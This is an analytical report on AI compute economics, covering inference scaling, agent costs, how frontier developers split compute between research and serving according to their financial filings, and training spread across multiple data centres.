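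Much of the lead that reasoning models have over older ones comes from their longer answers. Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7, an early reasoning model, scored 34 percentage points higher on a set of hard maths problems than the model it was probably built on. It would have scored only about 6 points higher if its answers had been as short as the older model's. The other 28 points came from reasoning up to 30 times as long. On graduate-level science questions, the training alone added 9 points and the longer reasoning added another 15.

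A developer can also have the model attempt a task many times and keep a successful attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 5 percent, 14 attempts give an even chance of at least one success, 45 give 90 percent and 90 give 99 percent. But the developer still has to find the successful attempt among the failures. If an automatic checker accepts every correct answer and 1 percent of wrong ones, an accepted answer is right 84 percent of the time. If the checker accepts 10 percent of wrong answers, that figure drops to 34 percent, and more attempts won't raise it. Repeated attempts therefore work well in mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a good set of tests rarely passes a wrong answer, but help much less with essays.

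Agents use both methods over longer periods. The model issues a command, receives the result and issues the next command, sometimes for hours. It has to process a growing record of its work, and it can start other agents to handle parts of the job. The programs it launches also use compute. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI while it runs, notes that scaling up inference sometimes costs as much as a small training run.

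### Trading training compute for inference

The two studies behind Ord's conversion between inference and training predate reasoning models. Andy Jones used board games in 2021, and Villalobos and Atkinson compared several techniques in 2023. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, summarises their results: ten times more inference often improves performance as much as three to ten times more pretraining. He suggests a rule of thumb within that range, which amounts to

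effective pretraining = actual pretraining × (increase in inference)^0.7

Under this rule, using ten times as much inference compute raises capability as much as using five times as much pretraining compute. Matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute takes about 700 times as much inference compute.

The rule holds only as long as the model can use the extra compute. Ord noted in early 2025 that many techniques reached a plateau that no amount of inference could lift, and that getting past it took substantial research. Those limits were already rising, as OpenAI had shown o3 still improving with 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. Under the rule, that increase would be equivalent to about 630 times more pretraining. However, some of o3's lead over o1-mini came from better training, so the comparison can't show how much the extra inference contributed.

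An example with invented prices shows when each option is cheaper. A developer can train a small model for $100 million that answers a question for 1 cent, or a large one for $1 billion with ten times the compute. Under the scaling laws of 2022, the large model has about 3.2 times as many parameters, so it answers for about 3.2 cents. To match it on a hard question, the small model needs about 27 times its usual inference, which costs 27 cents. The large model saves about 24 cents on each hard question, and

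break-even = extra training cost ÷ saving per task = $900 million ÷ $0.237 ≈ 3.8 billion tasks

The answer depends heavily on the exchange rate between the two kinds of compute.

| Extra inference needed to match ten times more pretraining | Cost per hard task on the small model | Hard tasks before the large model is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | $0.10 | 13 billion |
| 27 times (Ord's rule) | $0.27 | 3.8 billion |
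| 100 times | $1.00 | 0.9 billion |

A service that handles 100 million hard questions a day would pass the break-even point of 3.8 billion in 38 days. A laboratory with a few thousand research problems never would, so it should keep the small model and pay for long reasoning. If the tasks are long agent jobs that each cost a dollar instead of a cent at the ordinary level of inference, the break-even point falls to 38 million tasks.

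The large model costs 2.2 cents more on each easy question and answers it no better. If the developer uses it for every question and fewer than about one in twelve is hard, it never becomes cheaper, however many people use it. A bigger base model is therefore difficult to justify for a chatbot that mostly gets simple questions, unless the developer sends those to a smaller model. It is easier to justify for coding agents that need careful reasoning at most steps.

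### What a task costs in 2026

METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measured what agents achieve relative to what they cost on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated from interviews with two prolific contributors that a person needs about 16 hours to make training 1 percent faster, which costs $2,400 at $150 an hour. It started six agent runs from a record set in March 2026, gave them continuous access to four servers of H100 chips, and looked for the budget at which a person becomes better value than the agent. METR calls this budget the expenditure horizon.

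The horizons were between zero and $3,000, after more than $10,000 of spending. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the final programs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, then gained less from each additional dollar. METR's explanation is that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, so a second run does not double the gain. The results cover one problem and one set-up, which METR considers inefficient, and OpenAI has released stronger models since.

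Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most of these runs. If they make up 80 percent, a tenfold fall in the price of tokens cuts the total cost by only 18 percent.

Running agents continuously costs a lot in tokens alone. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* puts the cost of a hundred agents at about $13,000 each per month, or about $3,000 after optimisation. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, a person working 160 hours a month would cost about $24,000. But the bill measures only what the agents used, and a month of an agent's work may be worth much more or less than a month of a person's.

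Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of ability drops by a factor of five to ten each year, according to gu-log's blog post *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), which draws on his analysis of a very difficult maths benchmark. But Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, estimates that the number of tokens generated per task grew about 100,000-fold in seven years, or about fivefold a year. At the low end of Denain's range, the two trends cancel out. The hardest task that a new model can manage may then cost as much as the hardest one did a year earlier, even though last year's tasks have become much cheaper.

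Ord sees moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best agents is rising exponentially. A reanalysis of METR's data instead found that the ratio of an agent's cost to a person's, on the longest tasks each new frontier model could complete half the time, had not risen from one model to the next. Limiting spending to one thirty-second of the human cost barely slowed progress. Developers could still use more compute to help agents complete longer tasks, but on this evidence they have not needed to.

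Long tasks have another cost, which is failure. *Agent economics*, a rough model posted online, builds on Ord's idea that an agent has a half-life, the task length at which its success rate drops to half. For each further half-life, success halves again. If a failed attempt has to start over, then

cost per success = hourly cost × task length × 2^(task length ÷ half-life)

The cost of hiring a person grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If a person costs $150 an hour, an agent costs $5 an hour, and the agent's half-life is two hours, the agent is cheaper for tasks of up to about 10 hours. Making the agent ten times cheaper extends that limit to about 16 hours, while doubling its half-life extends it to about 20. *Agent economics* concludes that reliability matters far more than price, and that greatly improving reliability requires a breakthrough that some people place 5 to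 20 years away.

Reliability has improved much faster than that. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 13 percent in March. If a typical task takes six hours, this implies that the half-life rose from about two hours to about four in seven months. OpenAI acknowledges that researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to hand over.

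### Ord's argument about paying for each use

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord asks what would follow if developers kept increasing inference-time compute while training stayed near the scale of GPT-4. The high fixed cost of training had favoured a few very large firms. If the next hundredfold increase in compute goes into answering queries, each customer will cost much more to serve, and smaller companies may be better able to compete. Most of the up-front cost behind the argument that only states will afford the frontier would then become a running cost.

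He also argues that the chips that train a model can run millions of copies of it on the day it is ready. If each copy needs a hundred times more compute, the same chips can handle only 1 percent as many tasks. The first AI systems to match people at a job might therefore cost more than employing people. He adds that someone who stole a model's parameters would still have to pay most of the cost of using it, and that customers with more money would get better answers.

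Regulation would also have to change. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute to identify models that might be dangerous. Ord points out that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times more inference. *Beyond Training* finds that recent work on governance is converging on a compromise in which training thresholds remain a useful first filter, but regulators also need ways to monitor, verify and enforce rules while models run.

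The strongest evidence against Ord's scenario is that training did not stay near GPT-4's scale. OpenAI and others went back to larger pretraining runs, and a better base model makes each unit of inference more productive. Companies that want the best results now pay for both larger training runs and more inference.

Denain's figures suggest that the burden may not last long. If the price of a given ability falls five- to tenfold a year, a task that costs $1,000 today will cost $100 to $200 next year and $10 to $40 the year after. This weakens Ord's worry that good answers will stay out of reach for most people. It helps less if a company wants to sell the newest capability, because that company always pays the highest price.

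Others accept that costs are rising but dispute whether it matters. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, one participant cites OpenAI's claim that better models bring in the revenue for the next round of compute, so the value of the work may grow as fast as its cost. That depends on whether sales pay for that compute.

Rising costs per use already affect subscribers. In March 2026, some heavy users of Anthropic's Claude hit their five-hour usage limits within 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Anthropic had recently lowered a default setting that controls how the model thinks in its coding tool. Heim explains in the same article that a subscriber who uses AI ten times as much costs the provider about ten times as much, which a flat $20 a month cannot cover. OpenAI saves compute by having ChatGPT send simple questions to a model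 that answers at once.

Ord also describes a way for the cost to move back up front. A developer can have a model reason at great length, train a new model to produce the same results directly, and repeat. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. In each round, the program played 25,000 games against itself, using thousands of calls to its network to search for each move, and then trained the network to predict what the search would choose. A developer that does this with language models pays for large amounts of inference before it has anything to sell.

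### Inference that developers use themselves

Developers also run models for their own staff. Heim suggests dividing compute into research and serving instead of training and inference. A coding agent's compute would then count as serving when a paying customer uses it and as research when an OpenAI researcher does.

Until 2026 this internal use was small. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, read the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of coding agents off a company chart as about $50 in April, $150 in June and $600 in late August. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported on 18 November that the median was $2,400 in October. These amounts are at the list prices OpenAI charges outside developers. The heaviest users reach up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

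Epoch AI's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson, October 2026) fitted trend lines whose slope could change at certain dates and found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about once a month. The rise from $600 in August to $2,400 in October is close to that pace. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) counted tokens instead of dollars and found that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many in June 2026 as in November 2025, while the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many.

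Part of the growth comes from running more agents in parallel. OpenAI reported in September that its research organisation was getting 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday by mid-August, and The Rundown AI gives an average of 5.7 per researcher for October. Dividing the median spending by these hours gives about $24 per agent-hour in August and $53 in October. These figures are rough because they mix a median with an average, but they suggest that each hour of agent work also became more expensive, as we would expect from Ord's argument.

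OpenAI's cost is lower than the list price, which includes its margin. But the list price is a fair measure of the revenue OpenAI gives up when it uses capacity it could have sold. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that the world's capacity to generate tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grew about tenfold.

These agents work on the next model, not on customers' questions, so their value depends on how much they speed up research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The Rundown AI reported that OpenAI staff credited the company's Codex agent with helping to produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent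 would hypothetically have given up 40 percent of their team for three months' access to frontier agents. A developer that sees returns like these has reason to keep spending regardless of customer demand.

Restricting one kind of research frees chips for another. In August, OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model, and the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 percent within a week. Work on other models used about 85 percent of the freed chips.

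Chip supply limits how long the doubling can last. If OpenAI had 1,000 researchers, each using $2,400 of compute a day for 250 days, they would use $600 million a year at list prices. Four more monthly doublings would bring that to $9.6 billion, more than Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's total spending on research compute in 2025. A full year of monthly doubling would multiply use about 4,000 times, while the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in the year to November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. OpenAI would therefore soon have to take chips from customers, experiments or training runs.

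## What company accounts show about where the compute goes

Developers seldom publish how they divide their compute, so the best evidence comes from documents they prepared for investors. Journalists saw some of OpenAI's investor documents in 2024. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, had to publish detailed accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, followed on 26 October.

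OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the chips they use from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so their spending on compute is mostly rent.

### The final run's share of research

OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. It also reportedly recorded $1 billion for research compute, a cost it was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch assumed two years and so estimated that OpenAI paid about $2 billion for this research in 2024. OpenAI has not explained how it separates training from research, so Epoch combined them into a total of $5 billion.

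To find out how much of this went into final training runs, Epoch estimated the cost of the run for each main model that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and March 2025. For GPT-4.5, it estimated a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days at a rent of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Taking the geometric mean of each range gives about $390 million, which is four fifths of the cost of all the final runs. Together, those runs come to about $480 million, or 9.6 percent of the $5 billion.

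The share stays low even when these inputs change a lot. If OpenAI spread its research costs over three years instead of two, research compute rises to $6 billion and the share drops to 8 percent. If GPT-4.5's cluster, duration and rent were all at the top of their ranges, that run alone cost nearly $1.2 billion, and final runs still made up only about a quarter of the total. The investor documents are a weaker point because they date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter of that year are projections.

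Denain and Wu asked whether the same pattern held at MiniMax and Z.ai. They took research compute from the two companies' prospectuses and calculated the cost of final runs from FLOP counts. To allow for the delay before release, they matched each year's spending with the models released one quarter later. They ran the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, rent and unpublished FLOP counts.

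| Developer | Spending period | Research compute | Final runs | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | about $480 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | about $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | about $27 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one model, a video generator called Hailuo 02. MiniMax did not publish enough to estimate its training cost precisely, and Denain and Wu's 90 percent interval runs from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2 percent, with an interval from 6.4 to 23.5 percent. That figure is a little too low, because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. Z.ai's share is probably too high, because its $216 million covers compute bought from other companies but not its own servers.

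A company that follows the frontier should be able to skip many experiments, because the leaders have already shown what works. It can read their papers, study their models or train on their output. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. If followers can skip many experiments, they should use a larger share of their research compute for final runs than the leaders do. MiniMax fits this prediction, at least with Hailuo included, but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

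Z.ai spent about as large a share as OpenAI did on things other than final runs, which suggests that followers save much less than they would if they could skip every experiment. In that case, a follower could repeat OpenAI's 2024 work for about a tenth of the price, and only the companies that went first would face the full cost of the frontier.

### Research against serving

OpenAI's compute spending shifted from research toward inference between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 it spent $1.8 billion on inference, 26 percent of its compute spending. In 2025 the split between research and inference was roughly even, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Total spending on cloud compute grew from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion over the same period. If about $9 billion of the 2025 total went to research, as Epoch estimates, inference took the other $7 billion or so,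 about 45 percent.

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 offer a rough check on the $16.3 billion total. The accounts, which the technology writer Ed Zitron reported and the *Financial Times* verified, show costs of $34 billion. Cape Fear Advisors calculate in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that close to half of this, or nearly $17 billion, went to Microsoft. However, payments to Microsoft may cover more than compute, and OpenAI may also have rented chips elsewhere.

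Epoch AI had to infer Anthropic's serving costs from its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. The Information, a technology news site, reported that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models and had a gross margin of 40 percent on revenue of $4.5 billion. The other 60 percent of revenue, or $2.7 billion, therefore went on serving. Each ten points of error in the margin would change this figure by $450 million. At a margin of 30 percent, serving would take 43 percent of compute instead of 40.

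MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed both figures in their prospectuses.

| Developer | Period | Research compute | Serving compute | Serving's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about $9 billion | about $7 billion | about 45% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
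| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

Even disclosed numbers can be rough. For MiniMax, Epoch's two analyses give research compute of $142 million for nine months and $141 million for a full year that includes those nine months, so they must be counting slightly different things. The serving shares at MiniMax and Z.ai were low because neither company had many paying customers. Z.ai's revenue in the first half of 2025 was $27 million, less than a sixth of what it spent on research compute.

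### Anthropic's bill in 2026

Anthropic has the best-documented accounts of any frontier developer. It spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). An amended filing on 2 November added third-quarter spending of $9.863 billion, more than in the first two quarters combined. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, puts the nine-month total at $18.808 billion.

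Compute spending in single quarters can be calculated from these totals and the ratios of compute to revenue. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. According to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, the company earned a little under 70 cents in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025.

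| Quarter | Compute and infrastructure |
|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $0.9 billion |
| April to June 2025 | $1.4 billion |
| July to September 2025 | $2.0 billion |
| October to December 2025 | about $3.0 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $3.4 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $5.6 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $9.9 billion |

Anthropic's "compute and infrastructure" costs for the four quarters of 2025 add up to about $7.4 billion, more than the $6.8 billion that Epoch used for its split. Anthropic's figure may include costs that the press reports left out. Even if the whole difference went to serving, serving would have made up about 45 percent of the 2025 total.

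*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute spending at $433 million for 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year, and the company has committed to about $50 billion for 2026.

Most of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to research and development. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that less than a third went to serving customers. Serving therefore cost at most about $3 billion, and at least about $6 billion went to other uses, mainly research. That is about 50% more than Anthropic spent on research compute in all of 2025.

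Anthropic's accounts report its total compute bill, but the share spent on serving is an estimate that needs checking against other figures. Anthropic seems to have spent about 60 cents on serving for every dollar of revenue in 2025. At that rate, serving would have cost $9.8 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the entire compute bill. So the cost of serving per dollar of revenue must have dropped a great deal. If serving took less than a third of the bill, it cost no more than 18 cents per dollar of revenue.

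A fall from 60 cents to 18 in about a year is steep. Sacra lists ways Anthropic can cut the cost of serving, such as using more efficient models, reusing inputs it has already processed and keeping its chips busier. The 60-cent figure for 2025 may also be too high. Anthropic paid its cloud partners about $360 million that year, a share of what they earned from selling Claude. If the reported margin already counted these payments as a cost, serving compute cost closer to $2.3 billion, or 52 cents per dollar of revenue.

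Research would still have taken most of the compute even if the estimate of serving costs were considerably too low. Serving would have had to cost more than about 27 cents per dollar of revenue to account for over half of the compute bill. That is about 50% more than the estimate, though still less than half of the 2025 rate.

The balance between research and serving customers may have shifted in the third quarter. Revenue was 1.72 times the compute bill, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter, and Anthropic attributed the resulting drop in its margin mainly to $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute. If all of this extra capacity and a third of its other compute went to customers, serving took two thirds of the third-quarter bill and about half of the nine-month total. If the new capacity went mostly to research, as in the first half of the year, research still took the larger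 share.

### What the categories hide

Companies usually classify compute by its purpose rather than by the type of computation. Running rollouts, generating synthetic data and running agents for a company's own researchers therefore count as research, although most of that computation is inference.

Inference can take a much larger share of a developer's compute than serving does, as an example with invented shares shows. Suppose a developer uses a third of its compute for serving and two thirds for research. Half of the research compute goes to reinforcement learning, synthetic data and internal agents, and three quarters of that half goes to generating text. Generating text for research then takes a quarter of all compute. Together with serving, this brings inference to 58 percent of the total, so the company could accurately report either that serving takes a third of its compute or that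 inference takes more than half.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models on their own platforms, and the two developers account for these sales differently, which makes them harder to compare. Anthropic pays for the compute, records everything the customer pays as its own revenue and lists the partner's share as an expense (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). Until 2026, OpenAI recorded only its 20 percent cut of sales on Microsoft's platform and did not pay for the compute. Since renegotiating with Microsoft in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of those sales. The choice of accounting method can change estimates of a developer's compute by 10 to 25 percent.

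The missing compute is nearly all serving, so leaving it out overstates the share of OpenAI's compute that goes to research. Epoch's high estimate is that Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on chips equal to about a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. If those chips also cost a quarter as much as the fleet, they would have added $1.7 billion of serving in 2024 and raised serving's share of compute spending from 26 percent to 41. In 2025 they would have added about $4 billion and raised the share from about 45 percent to 56. On this estimate, OpenAI's models used more compute for customers than for research in 2025 only if Microsoft's chips are counted.

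Anthropic's figures already include this kind of serving. Epoch estimates that partner platforms brought in about $1 billion of Anthropic's 2025 revenue and that running Claude on them took about a tenth of its compute. Epoch based this on the $360 million of payments to partners and a report that Anthropic gives them about half of its gross margin on these sales. To split Anthropic's compute, however, Epoch used a gross margin of 40 percent. At that margin, partners would have received 20 percent of the sales, so their platforms would have brought in $1.8 billion and used about 16 percent of Anthropic's compute.

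*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) points out that Anthropic's accounting method also inflates its revenue relative to OpenAI's. The two companies' serving costs per dollar of revenue therefore can't be compared directly.

Spending is also a poor measure of how much computing a developer does. Chips often sit idle during experiments, between jobs, after failures or while researchers look for a bug, whereas engineers work hard to keep them busy in a final run. If OpenAI's final runs in 2024 reached 25 percent utilisation and the rest of its research half that, final runs would have taken 9.6 percent of the money but about 17 percent of the FLOP. Most of the computation would still have gone into other work.

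The price of chips varies too. Anthropic reportedly spent 42 percent as much on cloud compute as OpenAI in 2025. Yet an OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's data centre capacity at the end of that year at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's 1.9. OpenAI was estimating a rival's capacity, so the figure may be biased. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may also have added most of its capacity late in the year, and that the Amazon and Google chips it relies on heavily may be cheaper to rent than Nvidia's. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's compute bill rose 78 percent from the previous quarter, but its compute probably grew more slowly because it was paying more for short-term capacity.

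The "research and development" line in a company's accounts can include more than research compute. R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development spending in the first half of 2026 at $9.74 billion, which is 109 percent of its total spending on compute and infrastructure. The figure must therefore include other costs, such as researchers' pay, so it can't be used to calculate the share of compute that went to research.

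Future accounts will be harder to read because Anthropic has begun to buy some of its chips. A company records rent as an expense in the quarter when it uses the chips, but it spreads the cost of purchased chips over several years. Anthropic's capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026, so this difference hardly affects the figures so far. As it buys more chips, its reported compute expense will lag further behind the cash it pays out.

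### Whether inference takes most AI spending

Serving took a minority of compute spending at every company in the table, though OpenAI was close to half in 2025 and probably over half if Microsoft's serving is included at the high estimate. At Anthropic, serving's share seems to have fallen between 2025 and the first half of 2026 while sales grew enormously. For frontier developers, the accounts therefore do not support the common claim that inference now takes most of the money spent on AI. The claim may well be true if "inference" means a type of computation, but company accounts cannot confirm it because they do not separate reinforcement learning rollouts from the rest of research.

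The claim is more plausible for the industry as a whole. Frontier developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. Epoch's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's frontier laboratory and SpaceXAI at the end of 2025 total the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips. By then, Nvidia alone had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million. Google and Amazon also make AI chips, which provide much of Anthropic's capacity, so the world total is larger still.

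Much of the rest runs existing models. Google and Meta use AI chips to choose which ads to show, and cloud companies rent them to businesses that build products on finished models. Suppose, again with invented shares, that frontier developers use 40 percent of the world's AI compute and devote 40 percent of that to serving, while everyone else devotes 70 percent of theirs to running finished models. Inference would then take 58 percent of the total, even though frontier developers used most of their compute for research.

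Forecasts of inference's share from market research firms such as Gartner concern this wider market, and they count different things. Forecasts of spending on rented AI servers leave out the chips that Google and Meta own and use themselves, while forecasts of chip sales include them, along with chips used to choose advertisements. Sales figures alone cannot show whether a buyer will use a chip to answer customers or to generate rollouts. If a firm forecasts that inference will make up two thirds of the market, that does not mean a frontier developer can cover two thirds of its compute bill with current revenue from customers.

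Frontier developers' accounts weaken the case for judging affordability by the cost of a single giant training run. If final runs take about a tenth of research compute at Anthropic, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, and research takes two thirds of all its compute, final runs make up about 7 percent of Anthropic's compute bill. If they grew 2.5-fold in a year, the historical rate, they would add only about 10 percent to that bill. The bill has been growing about fourfold a year, so most of the increase must come from other spending.

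However, since rollouts and experiments cost more on a larger model, a developer that doubles the size of its largest run may also have to spend considerably more on the other nine tenths of its research. No company has published enough to show how closely spending on the largest run and spending on other research are linked. Anthropic was already spending around a billion dollars a month on research compute in the first half of 2026.

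## Whether the work can be spread over many sites and over time

A developer that spends a billion dollars a month on research compute needs many chips, but it may not need them all in one place or for one job. If it can spread the work over several sites, or keep the same chips busy with different jobs as demand changes, it can add capacity in smaller steps. Spreading work over sites and spreading it over time depend on different things, though people call both "distributed".

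### What has to travel

Chips that hold parts of the same copy of a model exchange partial results many times for every batch of text, so they have to be close together. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), which describes the company's newest AI data centres, calls the speed of light "a key bottleneck". Microsoft built its Atlanta site on two storeys partly to shorten the cables between racks.

Separate copies of the model exchange much less data. In pretraining, they only have to average their corrections to the parameters once per step, though none can start the next step until it has the average. Developers use this method, called data parallelism, to split a pretraining run between data centres. The traffic is still heavy. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, took about 235,000 steps, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*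 (2025). At 32 bits per correction, each site would send 2.7 terabytes at every step and receive as much. A 90-day run would need a step every 33 seconds. Over a typical home connection, one step would take eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

RL needs much less traffic because chips working on different rollouts don't have to exchange data. Suppose a developer trains a model of the same size in one city and generates the rollouts in another. Each update uses 4,096 rollouts of 10,000 tokens and takes ten minutes. At about four bytes per token, the rollouts sent to the training site total 0.16 gigabytes (GB). The new parameters sent back, at 16 bits each, total 1,300 GB, though the developer can reduce this by a factor of up to about 100 by sending only the parameters that changed.

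For serving, the developer copies the parameters to a site once, and after that only text moves between the site and its users. One of Microsoft's racks, with 72 chips and more than 14 terabytes of pooled memory, could hold about ten copies of the model. Serving can therefore run almost anywhere that has power for a few racks.

This table shows the link speed each job needs, in gigabits per second (Gbps), for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size. The serving row assumes a million people who each receive 50 tokens a second.

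| Job | What crosses the link | Amount | How often | Link needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | corrections to every parameter, both ways | 5,400 GB | every 33 seconds | 1,300 Gbps |
| RL | all the new parameters | 1,300 GB | every 10 minutes | 18 Gbps |
| RL | only the changed parameters | 13 GB | every 10 minutes | 0.18 Gbps |
| RL | finished rollouts | 0.16 GB | every 10 minutes | 0.002 Gbps |
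| Serving | text | 0.2 GB | every second | 1.6 Gbps |

The pretraining figure is a minimum because it assumes that the chips keep computing while the corrections travel. If the chips had to wait, the link would have to be about twenty times faster to limit the waiting to 5 percent of the time.

### Pretraining across data centres

Developers already split pretraining runs between buildings. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a synchronised run on several groups of 8,960 chips in more than one data centre. Hardware failed several times an hour, but Google's software continued the run without the failed parts, and the chips spent 93.4 percent of the run computing. OpenAI also used several clusters for GPT-4.5. Its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said the necessary compute "was not available as part of one cluster", according to a page of notes on the model, *GPT 4.5*.

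These sites can be close together, as Google's were, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* The same article mentions a test in which Nvidia trained a model of 340 billion parameters between two data centres 1,000 km apart. Microsoft has since used a dedicated fibre network to link its sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* Microsoft says it did this because the largest training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any single facility, but its announcement gives no results from a run split between the two sites. Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026), in *What’s next in Google AI infrastructure*, likewise describe a capability, that of connecting 134,000 of Google's newest training chips in one data centre and more than a million across several.

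Epoch AI took a pure pretraining run as the hardest case and calculated what would happen if it were spread over 23 sites next to gas power plants in the eastern United States. The sites would have 10 gigawatts of power in total and be connected by 4,800 km of fibre, which a signal crosses in 24 milliseconds. The model would have 72 trillion parameters. Making the batch larger than about 1.1 billion tokens would mostly waste compute, so the run would need 1.8 million steps, one every five seconds. With links of 6 million Gbps, thirty times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, the sites could exchange their corrections in 0.22 seconds, and the run would take at most 5 percent longer than on a single site.

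The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres. Nobody has tried anything on this scale, and Epoch AI acknowledges that permits, extra points of failure and more complicated software would cause problems. But if the estimate is even roughly right, fibre costs and the speed of light don't require a developer to put 10 gigawatts in one place.

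A developer can also send corrections less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains alone for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. The resulting model is slightly worse. Epoch AI estimates that a run split eight ways needs 1.5 times as much compute to reach the same quality, and by extrapolation a run split 10,000 ways would need six times as much.

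Google has since improved the method. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google pretrained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of only 2 to 5 Gbps, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have allowed. In a simulation with eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 Gbps of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gbps for conventional training.

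The method also handles chip failures better. If 1.2 million chips each failed once a year, one would fail every 26 seconds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulates this failure rate and finds that conventional training would do useful work 58 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for the new method, with similar benchmark scores. But all of these tests used small models, the largest with less than a fiftieth of DeepSeek-V3's parameters, so using the method for a frontier run now would be a considerable risk.

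### Reinforcement learning across regions

RL is further along, because companies already run it across regions in production. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor's job for Composer 2 used GPUs in three regions and ran the coding environments on CPUs in four. It generated rollouts in the United States and Europe. After each update, the training cluster uploaded the changes to ordinary cloud storage, and each site downloaded them and rebuilt the model. The whole model is about 2,000 GB, but the changes came to only "a handful of gigabytes". Training continued even though the rollout and environment services failed several times.

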